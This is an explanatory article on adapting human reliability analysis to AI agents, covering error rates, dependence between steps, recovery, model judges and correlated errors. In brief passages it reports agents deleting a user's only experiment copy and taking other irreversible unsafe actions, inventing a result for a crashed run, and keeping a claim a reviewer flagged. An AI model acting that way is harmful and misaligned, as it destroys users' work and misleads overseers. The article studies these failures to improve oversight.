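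Feedback may also affect the error rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that introduced the time horizon, reports that agents struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information on their own initiative. This is an impression from reading transcripts, and the study gives no multiplier for the effect.

Researchers have measured the effects of prompts and instructions more often. The table gives some results from work on confabulation, misreading and overgeneralization as multipliers like THERP's. Each rate is the share of cases with an unwanted outcome, such as a wrong answer or a missed question.

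| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stresses asking questions (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 0.4 |
| The same | Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 3.0 |
| Request to avoid inaccuracies (Peters and Chin-Yee) | DeepSeek | 46% | 87% | 1.9 |
| The same | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% | 0.8 |
| Credit for correct answers only (Kalai and colleagues) | GPT-5-mini | 20.8% | 76.7% | 3.7 |
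| Reminder of the rules before a change (Cuadron and colleagues) | Qwen3-Thinking | 42.0% | 32.0% | 0.8 |

The effects of wording are about as large as those in THERP, whose explicit multipliers go up to 10. But THERP applies the same stress multiplier to all experienced operators doing the same kind of task, whereas a wording multiplier is useful only for the model it was measured on.

THERP also multiplies factors together, such as those for stress and protective clothing. Cuadron and colleagues' safeguards allow a rough test of whether effects multiply in a model. Qwen3-Thinking failed at 42.0 percent of the corrected airline tasks without safeguards, 32.0 percent with reminders and 31.3 percent when the customer had to confirm each change. If the effects multiply, the two safeguards together should leave 42.0 × (32.0 ÷ 42.0) × (31.3 ÷ 42.0), or 23.8 percent. If they add, the result should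 be 42.0 − 10.0 − 10.7, or 21.3 percent. The measured rate was 21.3 percent, exactly as addition predicts, but with only 50 tasks the 2.5-point difference from the multiplied figure could easily be luck. GPT-5 gained much less from the safeguards, so neither the ratios nor the differences measured on one model apply to the other.

The robustness scores from Rabanser and colleagues can't be used directly in such a calculation, because they are ratios of success rates. If rewording lowers an agent's success rate to nine-tenths of its original value, an agent that started at 90 percent success sees its error rate nearly double, from 10 to 19 percent, while one that started at 50 percent sees its error rate rise by only a tenth, from 50 to 55 percent.

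Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider how HRA could account for AI systems that people work with, such as a decision aid for control room operators. An analyst could treat the system as part of an existing factor, such as software quality, task complexity or operator training. But nobody set the values of those factors with AI in mind, so Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and new factors. They add that a teamwork factor might apply if people came to regard the system more as a person than as software, which in 2024 seemed to them like science fiction. An analyst assessing a research agent has even less to work with, because the nominal error rates are missing as well as the factors.

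### Ord's half-life

A THERP analyst starts from a fixed list of steps, which an agent doesn't have. The time a person would need for the task can serve as a substitute measure of how many chances for error it contains. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in human time. Its success rate then declines with the length of the task in the same way as a radioactive substance decays:

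P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and T₅₀ is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, which corresponds to a 1.2 percent chance of failure per minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. A THERP event tree gives the same result if every step has the same error probability and any error means failure. Ord took the model's good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

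The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln p ÷ ln 0.5

If the error rate is constant, the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the 80 percent horizon at a quarter to a sixth of the 50 percent horizon.

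In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

P(success) = exp[−(t ÷ s)^k]

The parameter s is the scale, and k describes how the risk of failure changes during the task. If k is 1, the chance of failure per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes.

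| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 51 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic, which matches the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. According to Ord, the log-logistic curve's 99 percent horizon is twenty times as long as the Weibull curve's. He concludes that 99 percent horizons are very uncertain.

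METR's researchers didn't consider their data sufficient for a confident estimate even at a 95 percent success rate. That is a serious limitation for reliability analysis, because the nominal human error probabilities that Bell and Swain use are all 0.01 or lower, equivalent to success rates of at least 99 percent. In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues argue that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs a success rate between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

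The 50 percent horizon is easier to measure, but it isn't fixed either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results depend more on analysts' choices as models come to solve most of the tasks. Correcting one modeling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

The time a task takes humans can also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. METR doesn't regard a time horizon as meaningful for such a benchmark.

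### Falling risk or a mixture of tasks

If the chance of failure really fell during a task, a supervisor could relax once an agent had passed the first hour. The curves can't establish that it falls, because each point on them comes from different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easier, and the agent has a half-life of 4 hours on them, while the other half are harder, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The risk of failure per minute is constant within each task.

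| Human time | Success, easier tasks | Success, harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

With a single constant error rate, a 55 percent success rate at one hour would mean about 30 percent at two hours and 9 percent at four. The average declines more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easier ones. An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that the risk falls as the agent works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from a mixture of easier and harder tasks, and that the overall risk could appear to fall even if it rises within each task.

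Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. In the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 71 percent of the easier one-hour tasks (0.84 squared) and 6 percent of the harder ones. The average is 38 percent, the same as its success rate for a single run on two-hour tasks. Zhao shows that the two rates match whenever the risk is constant within tasks. If the risk falls during a task, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a task longer than two hours, and if the risk rises, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours.

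Zhao applied the test to METR's public records. In the main analyses, no model's 95 percent interval clearly indicated a falling risk. In the older of two data sets, the intervals for all five of the strongest models indicated a rising risk. In the newer set, the intervals for nine of ten models also indicated a rising risk. None of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people rather than estimated the time they would need.

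The test assumes that repeated runs are independent, that longer tasks contain the same mix of easier and harder kinds as shorter ones, and that the success curve has a particular shape. Zhao concedes that the data can't verify these assumptions. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and programming, though Zhao reports having checked the results. It gives good reason to doubt that risk falls during a task, but much weaker evidence that it rises. An apparent rise could also mean that a task's difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it. Researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

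### New versions and missing denominators

Analysts still use THERP's 1983 figures in industries and with technology that the handbook never covered, as Skogstad and colleagues point out. This is partly defensible because people read a meter much as they did then. Models change far faster, as the gap between the error rates of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA shows. A researcher can't adjust old error rates for a new version with one general factor, because calibration improved across the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested while consistency hardly did.

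Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore tie any reliability claim to an exact configuration. Anyone who changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the documents the system searches must retest whatever the change affects. For instance, a maintenance assistant may retrieve an outdated procedure, the model may present it as current, and a technician may follow it, even though no single component seems to have failed.

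Retesting is expensive when errors are rare. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than 1 time in 100, a researcher needs about 300 runs without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The projects of Kirgis and colleagues each had up to $3,000 for use of the model, so 300 runs of similar projects could cost $900,000 for one version.

Reports of failures in everyday use are easier to collect, but Pan and colleagues warn that incident counts don't give a rate without a record of exposure, meaning the amount of use. Suppose one agent causes 12 reported incidents in 60,000 tasks and another causes 3 in 3,000. The second has five times as many reported incidents per task. Li and colleagues' collection of agent failures can't provide an error rate because it doesn't record exposure.

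The numerator, the count of failures, also needs a definition. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is unsound. They count a referral to a person as a success if the system makes it after identifying its evidence as incomplete. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined would grade both cases the opposite way. Classical reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use this definition for agents because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks to expect or which conditions to assume.

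### Weighting error rates by use

Software engineers describe the expected tasks in an operational profile, a list of the kinds of demand that users will make and how often they will make each. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, build their method, HIP-LLM, around such profiles. In the simplest case, the overall failure rate is the sum of each kind of task's failure rate multiplied by its share of use, and

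P(no failure in n tasks) = (1 − overall failure rate)ⁿ

With invented figures, two researchers who use the same model can expect very different results:

| Kind of task | Failure rate | Share of use, first researcher | Share of use, second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scripts | 2% | 70% | 20% |
| Finding sources | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Choosing statistical tests | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | 5.4% | 13.4% |
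| **Ten tasks without a failure** | | 57% | 24% |

A benchmark score also depends on the mix of tasks the benchmark's developers chose, so it predicts a user's experience only if the user's mix is similar.

In practice, the individual failure rates are uncertain. HIP-LLM groups related tasks, so results for Python programming also inform the estimate for C++, but it treats law and programming as independent. It also starts from a range of prior assumptions about each rate and gives bounds on the final probability, so an analyst with little data gets a wide range rather than a falsely precise figure.

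The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and that its outcome doesn't depend on earlier tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents for this reason, because an agent's steps share a memory and depend on each other's results. A researcher might avoid this problem by treating a whole run as one task, provided that runs share no memory. But few researchers have a long series of comparable projects. Three successful projects in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 63 percent, by the same calculation that requires 300 successes to establish a rate below 1 in 100.

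## Whether errors are independent and get caught

THERP adjusts for dependence between errors within a task and for recovery from them. Researchers can now estimate both for agents from step-by-step records of their runs. A researcher who treats a whole run as one task can ignore how its steps affect each other, but then can't tell where in the run a check would help most.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed records, covering 2,518 runs: 1,851 on computer-use tasks in a text terminal, 565 on software repairs, and 102 on analyses of biological data. A step consists of the agent's reasoning, its action and the computer's response, but only the reasoning and the action can be wrong. A step counts as an error if it is a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time,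 and leads the task away from a solution. Reading the wrong file would not normally count.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (a kappa of 0.77) and on which step it was (0.73). For the science runs, at least, the labeling screen showed a language model's suggestions. The labelers had to verify these, but the suggestions may still have made their answers more similar. For software and computer use, Rahman and colleagues also have labels for every later step, adapted from the datasets that supplied the runs.

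The runs in those two domains come from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so newer agents may have different rates. The preprint still has placeholders for some analyses, and a few of its numbers are slightly inconsistent, so the large differences it reports are more trustworthy than the exact values.

### Errors that follow errors

After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software and 5.3 percent in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4 and 58.1 percent. The rate after a correct step is a reasonable estimate of N, the starting error rate in THERP's dependence formulas.

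| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (N) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| THERP's prediction after a wrong step, low dependence | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Moderate dependence | 16.9% | 18.8% |
| High dependence | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| Measured after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

The software figure is between the values for moderate and high dependence, closer to high, and the computer-use figure is slightly above the value for high. Assuming moderate dependence, as Bell and Swain suggest for unclear cases, would give less than half the measured rate for software and about a third of the measured rate for computer use.

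Part of the effect may come from how the labelers counted. If an agent takes six steps to carry out a bad plan, the labels may record six errors where a person would see one. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort 6,967 wrong steps into fresh errors and consequences of earlier ones. The share of fresh errors fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45 percent of all errors but only 24 percent of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors made up 35 percent of all errors and 46 percent of first mistakes. A supervisor who only counted errors would therefore spend a lot of effort on bad commands that resulted from a bad plan. Two models agreed only moderately on which errors were fresh (a kappa of 0.64), so the shares are approximate.

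A more serious objection is that differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern without any error causing another. Suppose the agent gets 40.4 percent of its steps wrong, at random, on the hardest 12 percent of software tasks and makes no errors on the rest. A wrong step can then come only from a hard task, so the next step is wrong 40.4 percent of the time. Most correct steps come from easy tasks, so the error rate after a correct step is 3.0 percent. These rates match the measured ones. Errors in the real data are spread more widely, since 46 percent of the software runs contain at least one wrong step, but smaller differences in difficulty could still explain part of the pattern.

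### A run of 28 steps

Suppose the agent does a software task in 28 steps, the study's average, and each step depends only on the one before it. If the first step also has an error rate of 3.0 percent, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.97²⁸, or 43 percent.

An analyst who ignored dependence would use the overall share of wrong steps as the chance of error at every step. In a long run with these rates, that share settles at 0.030 ÷ (0.030 + 0.596), or 4.8 percent, where 0.596 is the chance that a correct step follows a wrong one. With 28 independent steps, the chance of no error would be 0.952²⁸, or 25 percent.

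| | Independent steps | Steps that depend on the last one | Actual software runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a wrong step | 25% | 43% | 54% |
| Wrong steps per run, all runs | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wrong steps per run, runs with at least one | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Each column has about the same total number of errors, but distributed differently across runs. Assuming independence overstates the share of runs affected (75 percent instead of 57) and understates how many errors each affected run contains. The last column, calculated from the step counts that Rahman and colleagues publish, shows that the real errors were even more concentrated than the simple dependence model predicts.

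The gap is wider in computer use. The dependence model predicts that 17 percent of runs of average length (33 steps) will have no wrong step, but 55 percent of actual runs had none. Short runs explain some of the difference because they offer fewer chances for error, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the tasks, or the agents attempting them, also differ a good deal. The objection about difficulty is therefore partly right, and the previous error alone probably doesn't explain the jump from 5.3 to 58.1 percent.

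Concentrated errors are easier to find for someone who checks only a sample of steps. If two of 28 steps are wrong, a random sample of five includes at least one wrong step 33 percent of the time. If three are wrong, the chance is 46 percent. Someone who finds a wrong step should look closely at the steps around it.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can test whether errors cause further errors by changing the errors in an agent's history while keeping the task the same. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* did this with a very simple task. The model received a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn it got a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added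 the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a carried-over error alone couldn't make a later answer wrong.

Even large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect with an error-free history, got worse as the researchers added errors to that history. This is good evidence that earlier errors make later ones more likely, because the difficulty of the task never changed. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

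That result does not extend to all reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to verify each solution before writing a new one. Performance typically fell by 10 to 20 percent. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a single wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52 to 18 percent and Nemotron-32B's from 84 to 68 percent. Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing and GPT-5 lost less than a percentage point, although GPT-5 lost almost six points on a second set. Each set had only 10 to 13 problems, chosen because strong models sometimes got them wrong.

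What the models had to read may explain the difference between the two studies. The Qwen3 models could ignore a list of old totals, but Cheng and colleagues made their models work through a faulty argument. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the new answers were structured like the wrong ones, which suggests that the models reused part of the faulty reasoning. Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong did not restore their performance. An agent that rereads its own notes is probably closer to the situation Cheng and colleagues tested.

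Confidence offers a model only limited protection against earlier errors in its context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on the same problems with and without such errors. GPT-4.1's accuracy with no earlier errors barely predicted its accuracy after two (a rank correlation of 0.13). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52.

One remedy is to clear the context before retrying. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites earlier work in which retries failed more often when the failed attempt was still in the context. But clearing the context also discards what the agent learned from the failure. The paper studies agents that run on small models and repeat a command they have just seen fail. Its solution is to block only that command and keep the rest. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports some success from showing the model only its most recent turns, but this works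 only when the agent doesn't need the earlier ones.

### How often agents recover

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent makes a mistake but still solves the task. Agents recovered in 30.5 percent of the runs with a mistake. In 38.5 percent of those runs, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When agents noticed a mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

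ASEP, the simplified version of THERP, assumes that recovery fails 10 percent of the time, but in these runs it failed 69.5 percent of the time. The comparison is loose because ASEP's figure covers checks that a plant has set up to catch errors, while these agents worked unsupervised. Still, an analyst who used ASEP's figure for an unsupervised agent would greatly underestimate how often recovery fails.

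A single recovery rate also hides a large difference between domains. In software, the agents' reasoning missed the first mistake in 76 percent of cases, but they still solved 72 percent of the tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed the first mistake but solved only 19 percent of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test exposes an error that the agent overlooked, and a passing test confirms the repair, while a terminal task often provides neither. In the few science runs, agents did badly at both noticing mistakes and recovering from them.

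This explanation is plausible, but the software mistakes may also have been less harmful. The published shares imply that agents solved about 78 percent of the software tasks in which the labelers found no mistake, and that a mistake lowered the success rate by only about six points. In computer use, a mistake lowered the rate from roughly 52 percent to 19 percent. Either testing undid most of the damage in software, or many of the mistakes did little damage to begin with. Rahman and colleagues describe the contrast between domains as directional.

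Within each domain, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether an agent recovered from it. Software agents recovered 76 percent of the time whether they noticed or not, and computer-use agents recovered 18 percent of the time if they noticed and 16 percent if they didn't. Some people, too, can see that something is wrong without knowing how to fix it. A supervisor therefore can't take an acknowledgment in the log, such as "I made an error earlier", as a sign that the agent has fixed the error.

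Labelers marked the last step as correct in 84.1 percent of failed software and computer-use runs. A high figure is expected, because most steps are correct and a final step that only reads a file can't count as an error. Still, someone who inspects only the last step of a failed run will usually see nothing wrong. In about 43 percent of the failed runs, the labelers could not identify any first mistake. These failures built up gradually, so a method that looks for the decisive wrong step would not find one.

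Some errors can't be undone even if someone notices them. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. A search for suspicious commands would have missed 77 percent of them. The researcher has to prevent irreversible actions, for example by denying the agent permission to delete old results.

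### Asking a model to find the mistake

If agents rarely catch their own errors, another model might catch them. Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete records of runs and asked for the first wrong step, if there was one. The first two columns show how often each model found the exact step in runs that contained a mistake. The last two cover an easier task, judging whether a software run contained a mistake at all.

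| Judge | Exact step found, software | Exact step found, computer use | Faulty software runs it flagged | Flagged software runs that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
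| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

In each domain, every judge found the exact step in fewer than a third of the runs. The judges often came close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in 49 percent of the software runs. That is useful to a researcher who reads the surrounding steps anyway. The judges did better on the much shorter science runs, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63 percent of the time.

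Detecting a faulty run seems easier, but the scores should be compared with those of a judge that flags every run. Such a judge would be right 51 percent of the time, because 306 of the 600 software runs in this test contained a mistake, so 61 percent is a modest improvement. GPT-5.5 flagged 82 percent of the faulty runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 55 percent of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17 percent of the sound runs but missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. On F1, the usual combined score, the judge that flags every run would get 67.5 percent, better than every model except GPT-5.5, which got 69.9.

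HRA usually counts only the errors a checker misses, and by that measure GPT-5.5 is the best judge in the table. But if two in five alarms are false, a researcher who must investigate every one will soon stop taking them seriously.

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to do the job. It has 4 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the other judges. They started from 1,904 labeled runs and had Gemini 3 Flash write an explanation for each step's label. They first trained Scout to reproduce these explanations, then had it label steps on its own and rewarded correct labels. Because most steps are correct, the reward for a faulty run had to discourage labeling every step correct. It multiplies the success rate on correct steps by the success rate on wrong steps, so labeling every step correct scores zero. Averaging the two rates would have given that strategy half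 the full reward.

They report that Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than the larger models, and that it also finds them in the science runs, a domain it was not trained on. They also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at a task. In the table, "single attempt" is the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 without selection.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Scout chooses |
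|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is useful but amounts to only seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench the gain is small, and Gemini 3 Flash, at 77.4 percent, did almost as well as Scout. Choosing the best attempt works only if at least one attempt is good. The results suggest that labeled examples of failure can improve a checker more than making it larger. But Scout was trained on the same kinds of software and terminal tasks where it achieved these gains, so a researcher with unusual experiments might need to label some runs first.

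### Models that review their own work

The simplest way to check an agent's work is to ask the agent to review it. This is common practice, although few people in a human team would accept an author as the only reviewer of their own report. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that self-review is unreliable without outside feedback.

In its own, slightly different experiment, the researchers took correct step-by-step solutions, changed one step to make it wrong, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. The model corrected the error in 27 percent of the continuations, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45 percent, and reached a wrong answer because of the error in 28 percent. Models can therefore recover from many errors, usually without mentioning them. This fits the finding that agents recover about as often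 when they don't notice a mistake as when they do. But the model had solved each of these problems correctly before the researchers inserted the error, so it had the knowledge to recover, which it may lack when the error is its own.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach self-correction by inserting artificial errors into chains of reasoning and training models to recognize and fix them. The models did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks, because their own errors differed from the artificial ones. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated it.

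*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* had models recheck their previous total at every turn of the running-total task. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck.

Repeated self-revision can make answers worse. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solution, its accuracy gradually declined. When the same model solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose. Errors in one attempt couldn't carry over to another, although all the attempts came from the same model. Majority voting doesn't always help this much, and it brought only a marginal gain on the running-total task.

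A copy of the model can still be a useful critic. In the project of Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewing copy warned the agent about its sweeping claim, but the agent kept it. A researcher who uses a model as a reviewer should therefore read the criticisms as well as the revised paper.

### Shared errors between different models

A model from another company is a less independent check if it tends to make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they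 chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but this explains only part of the effect. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. A researcher who picks the two best models may therefore get a less independent pair than expected.

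THERP requires the probability that the second model errs when the first has erred. These percentages don't give that probability, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. The agreement rate matters for a check that compares answers. Suppose an agent gives 100 wrong answers to questions with four options, and a second model gets 20 of these questions wrong. If the second model picks the same wrong answer as the agent 60 percent of the time, it confirms 12 of the errors, compared with about 7 if it chose at random among the wrong options. If the questions that mislead the agent also tend to mislead the second model, it will get more than 20 wrong.

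Kim and colleagues found this problem when one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it inflated scores especially for models from its own company. It also marked down more accurate models when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong.

Adding more models to a vote may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Including weaker models can be enough to put a vote below the best model, but if 15 models were each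 right only 75 percent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. Shared errors are the most likely reason the majority scored only 84.3 percent.

An older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 did. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, in which case the models were right. But if errors were independent, so many models would almost never all miss the same question, so either way the errors have a common source.

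Agents that work together can also make the same errors because they read each other's output. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, and so reach a false consensus. They list this separately from the weaknesses that agents share because they run on similar models. The two problems need different remedies, since hiding the first agent's conclusion from the second prevents it from simply agreeing but doesn't change what both learned in training. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that run on the same model, because such agents tend to fail together.

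### Human double-checking

Two people who check the same work are not independent either, which is why THERP has a dependence model. In *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis* (1995), Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues criticized existing methods for failing to account for dependent actions across the phases of an accident. They used events at real plants to trace dependence to common processes, common performance shaping factors and the condition of the plant. For example, two operators might follow the same faulty procedure, work the same exhausting shift or rely on the same broken gauge.

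All of these have counterparts in a pair of agents. Both may work from the researcher's ambiguous instruction, have contexts full of old errors, or read the same mislabeled file. Two copies of one model also share all their training, which no two operators do. A human colleague brings different experience and can ask the researcher what "held-out" meant.

A researcher can control what a second copy of an agent knows much more easily than what a colleague knows. A colleague who has heard that the method worked can't forget it, but a second copy can start with only the raw data and the question. This removes one source of dependence with almost no effort. It doesn't justify multiplying the two copies' error rates as if their errors were independent, because no study described here has measured how often a second copy misses an error that the first made in a research project.

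Without such a measurement, THERP's high-dependence formula can illustrate how much dependence could matter. Suppose 100 experiments have wrong results. Under high dependence, a reviewer who would normally miss 1 error in 100 misses 50 or 51. A cruder check that misses 30 percent, but for unrelated reasons, misses 30. The researcher would catch more errors with the crude check than with a better reviewer.

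### Checks that bring in new evidence

The crude check has an advantage because it doesn't ask anyone to judge the same text again. A failing software test, an error message or a log file can contradict an agent no matter how convincing its reasoning is. The researcher in the imaginary experiment has several checks of this sort available, and each exposes different errors:

| Check | An error it exposes | An error it misses |
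|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's code again from the original files | The invented rate for the crashed third run | A script that reads the validation questions instead of the untouched ones |
| Open the cited sources | A reference that doesn't exist, or doesn't support the claim | A mistake in the source itself |
| Test the trained models on fresh questions | An improvement that came from choosing settings on the same questions | A conclusion about models that nobody tested |

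A check can be independent of one error but not of another. Rerunning the code is an excellent way to catch an invented number, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote in its summary. But if the script reads the wrong file, rerunning it will produce the same misleading rate. A match then confirms only that the agent reported its output honestly. To catch the wrong file, the researcher could have somebody who hasn't seen the script write a new one from the same instruction. Another agent given this task may misread "held-out" in the instruction as the first agent did.

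Opening a source is quick, and a program can check whether it exists, but judging whether it supports the claim requires reading it. A model can do much of this reading if it is given the passage, but a model that relies on memory may repeat the error that produced the false citation. Whoever checks the claim should read the passage before the agent's summary of it, so that the summary doesn't influence what they find.

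Fresh data are usually the most expensive of the three, but they test more of the experiment at once. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 20 settings made a useless method seem to lower the rate of false answers from 22 to 18.5 percent. On 500 new questions, the expected rate for the chosen setting is 22 percent again, whatever the agent believed about its data. But the new questions must come from outside the agent's work. If the agent writes them itself, it may favor questions on which its method does well. If it also writes the answer key, the key may contain the same errors as the tested model's answers.
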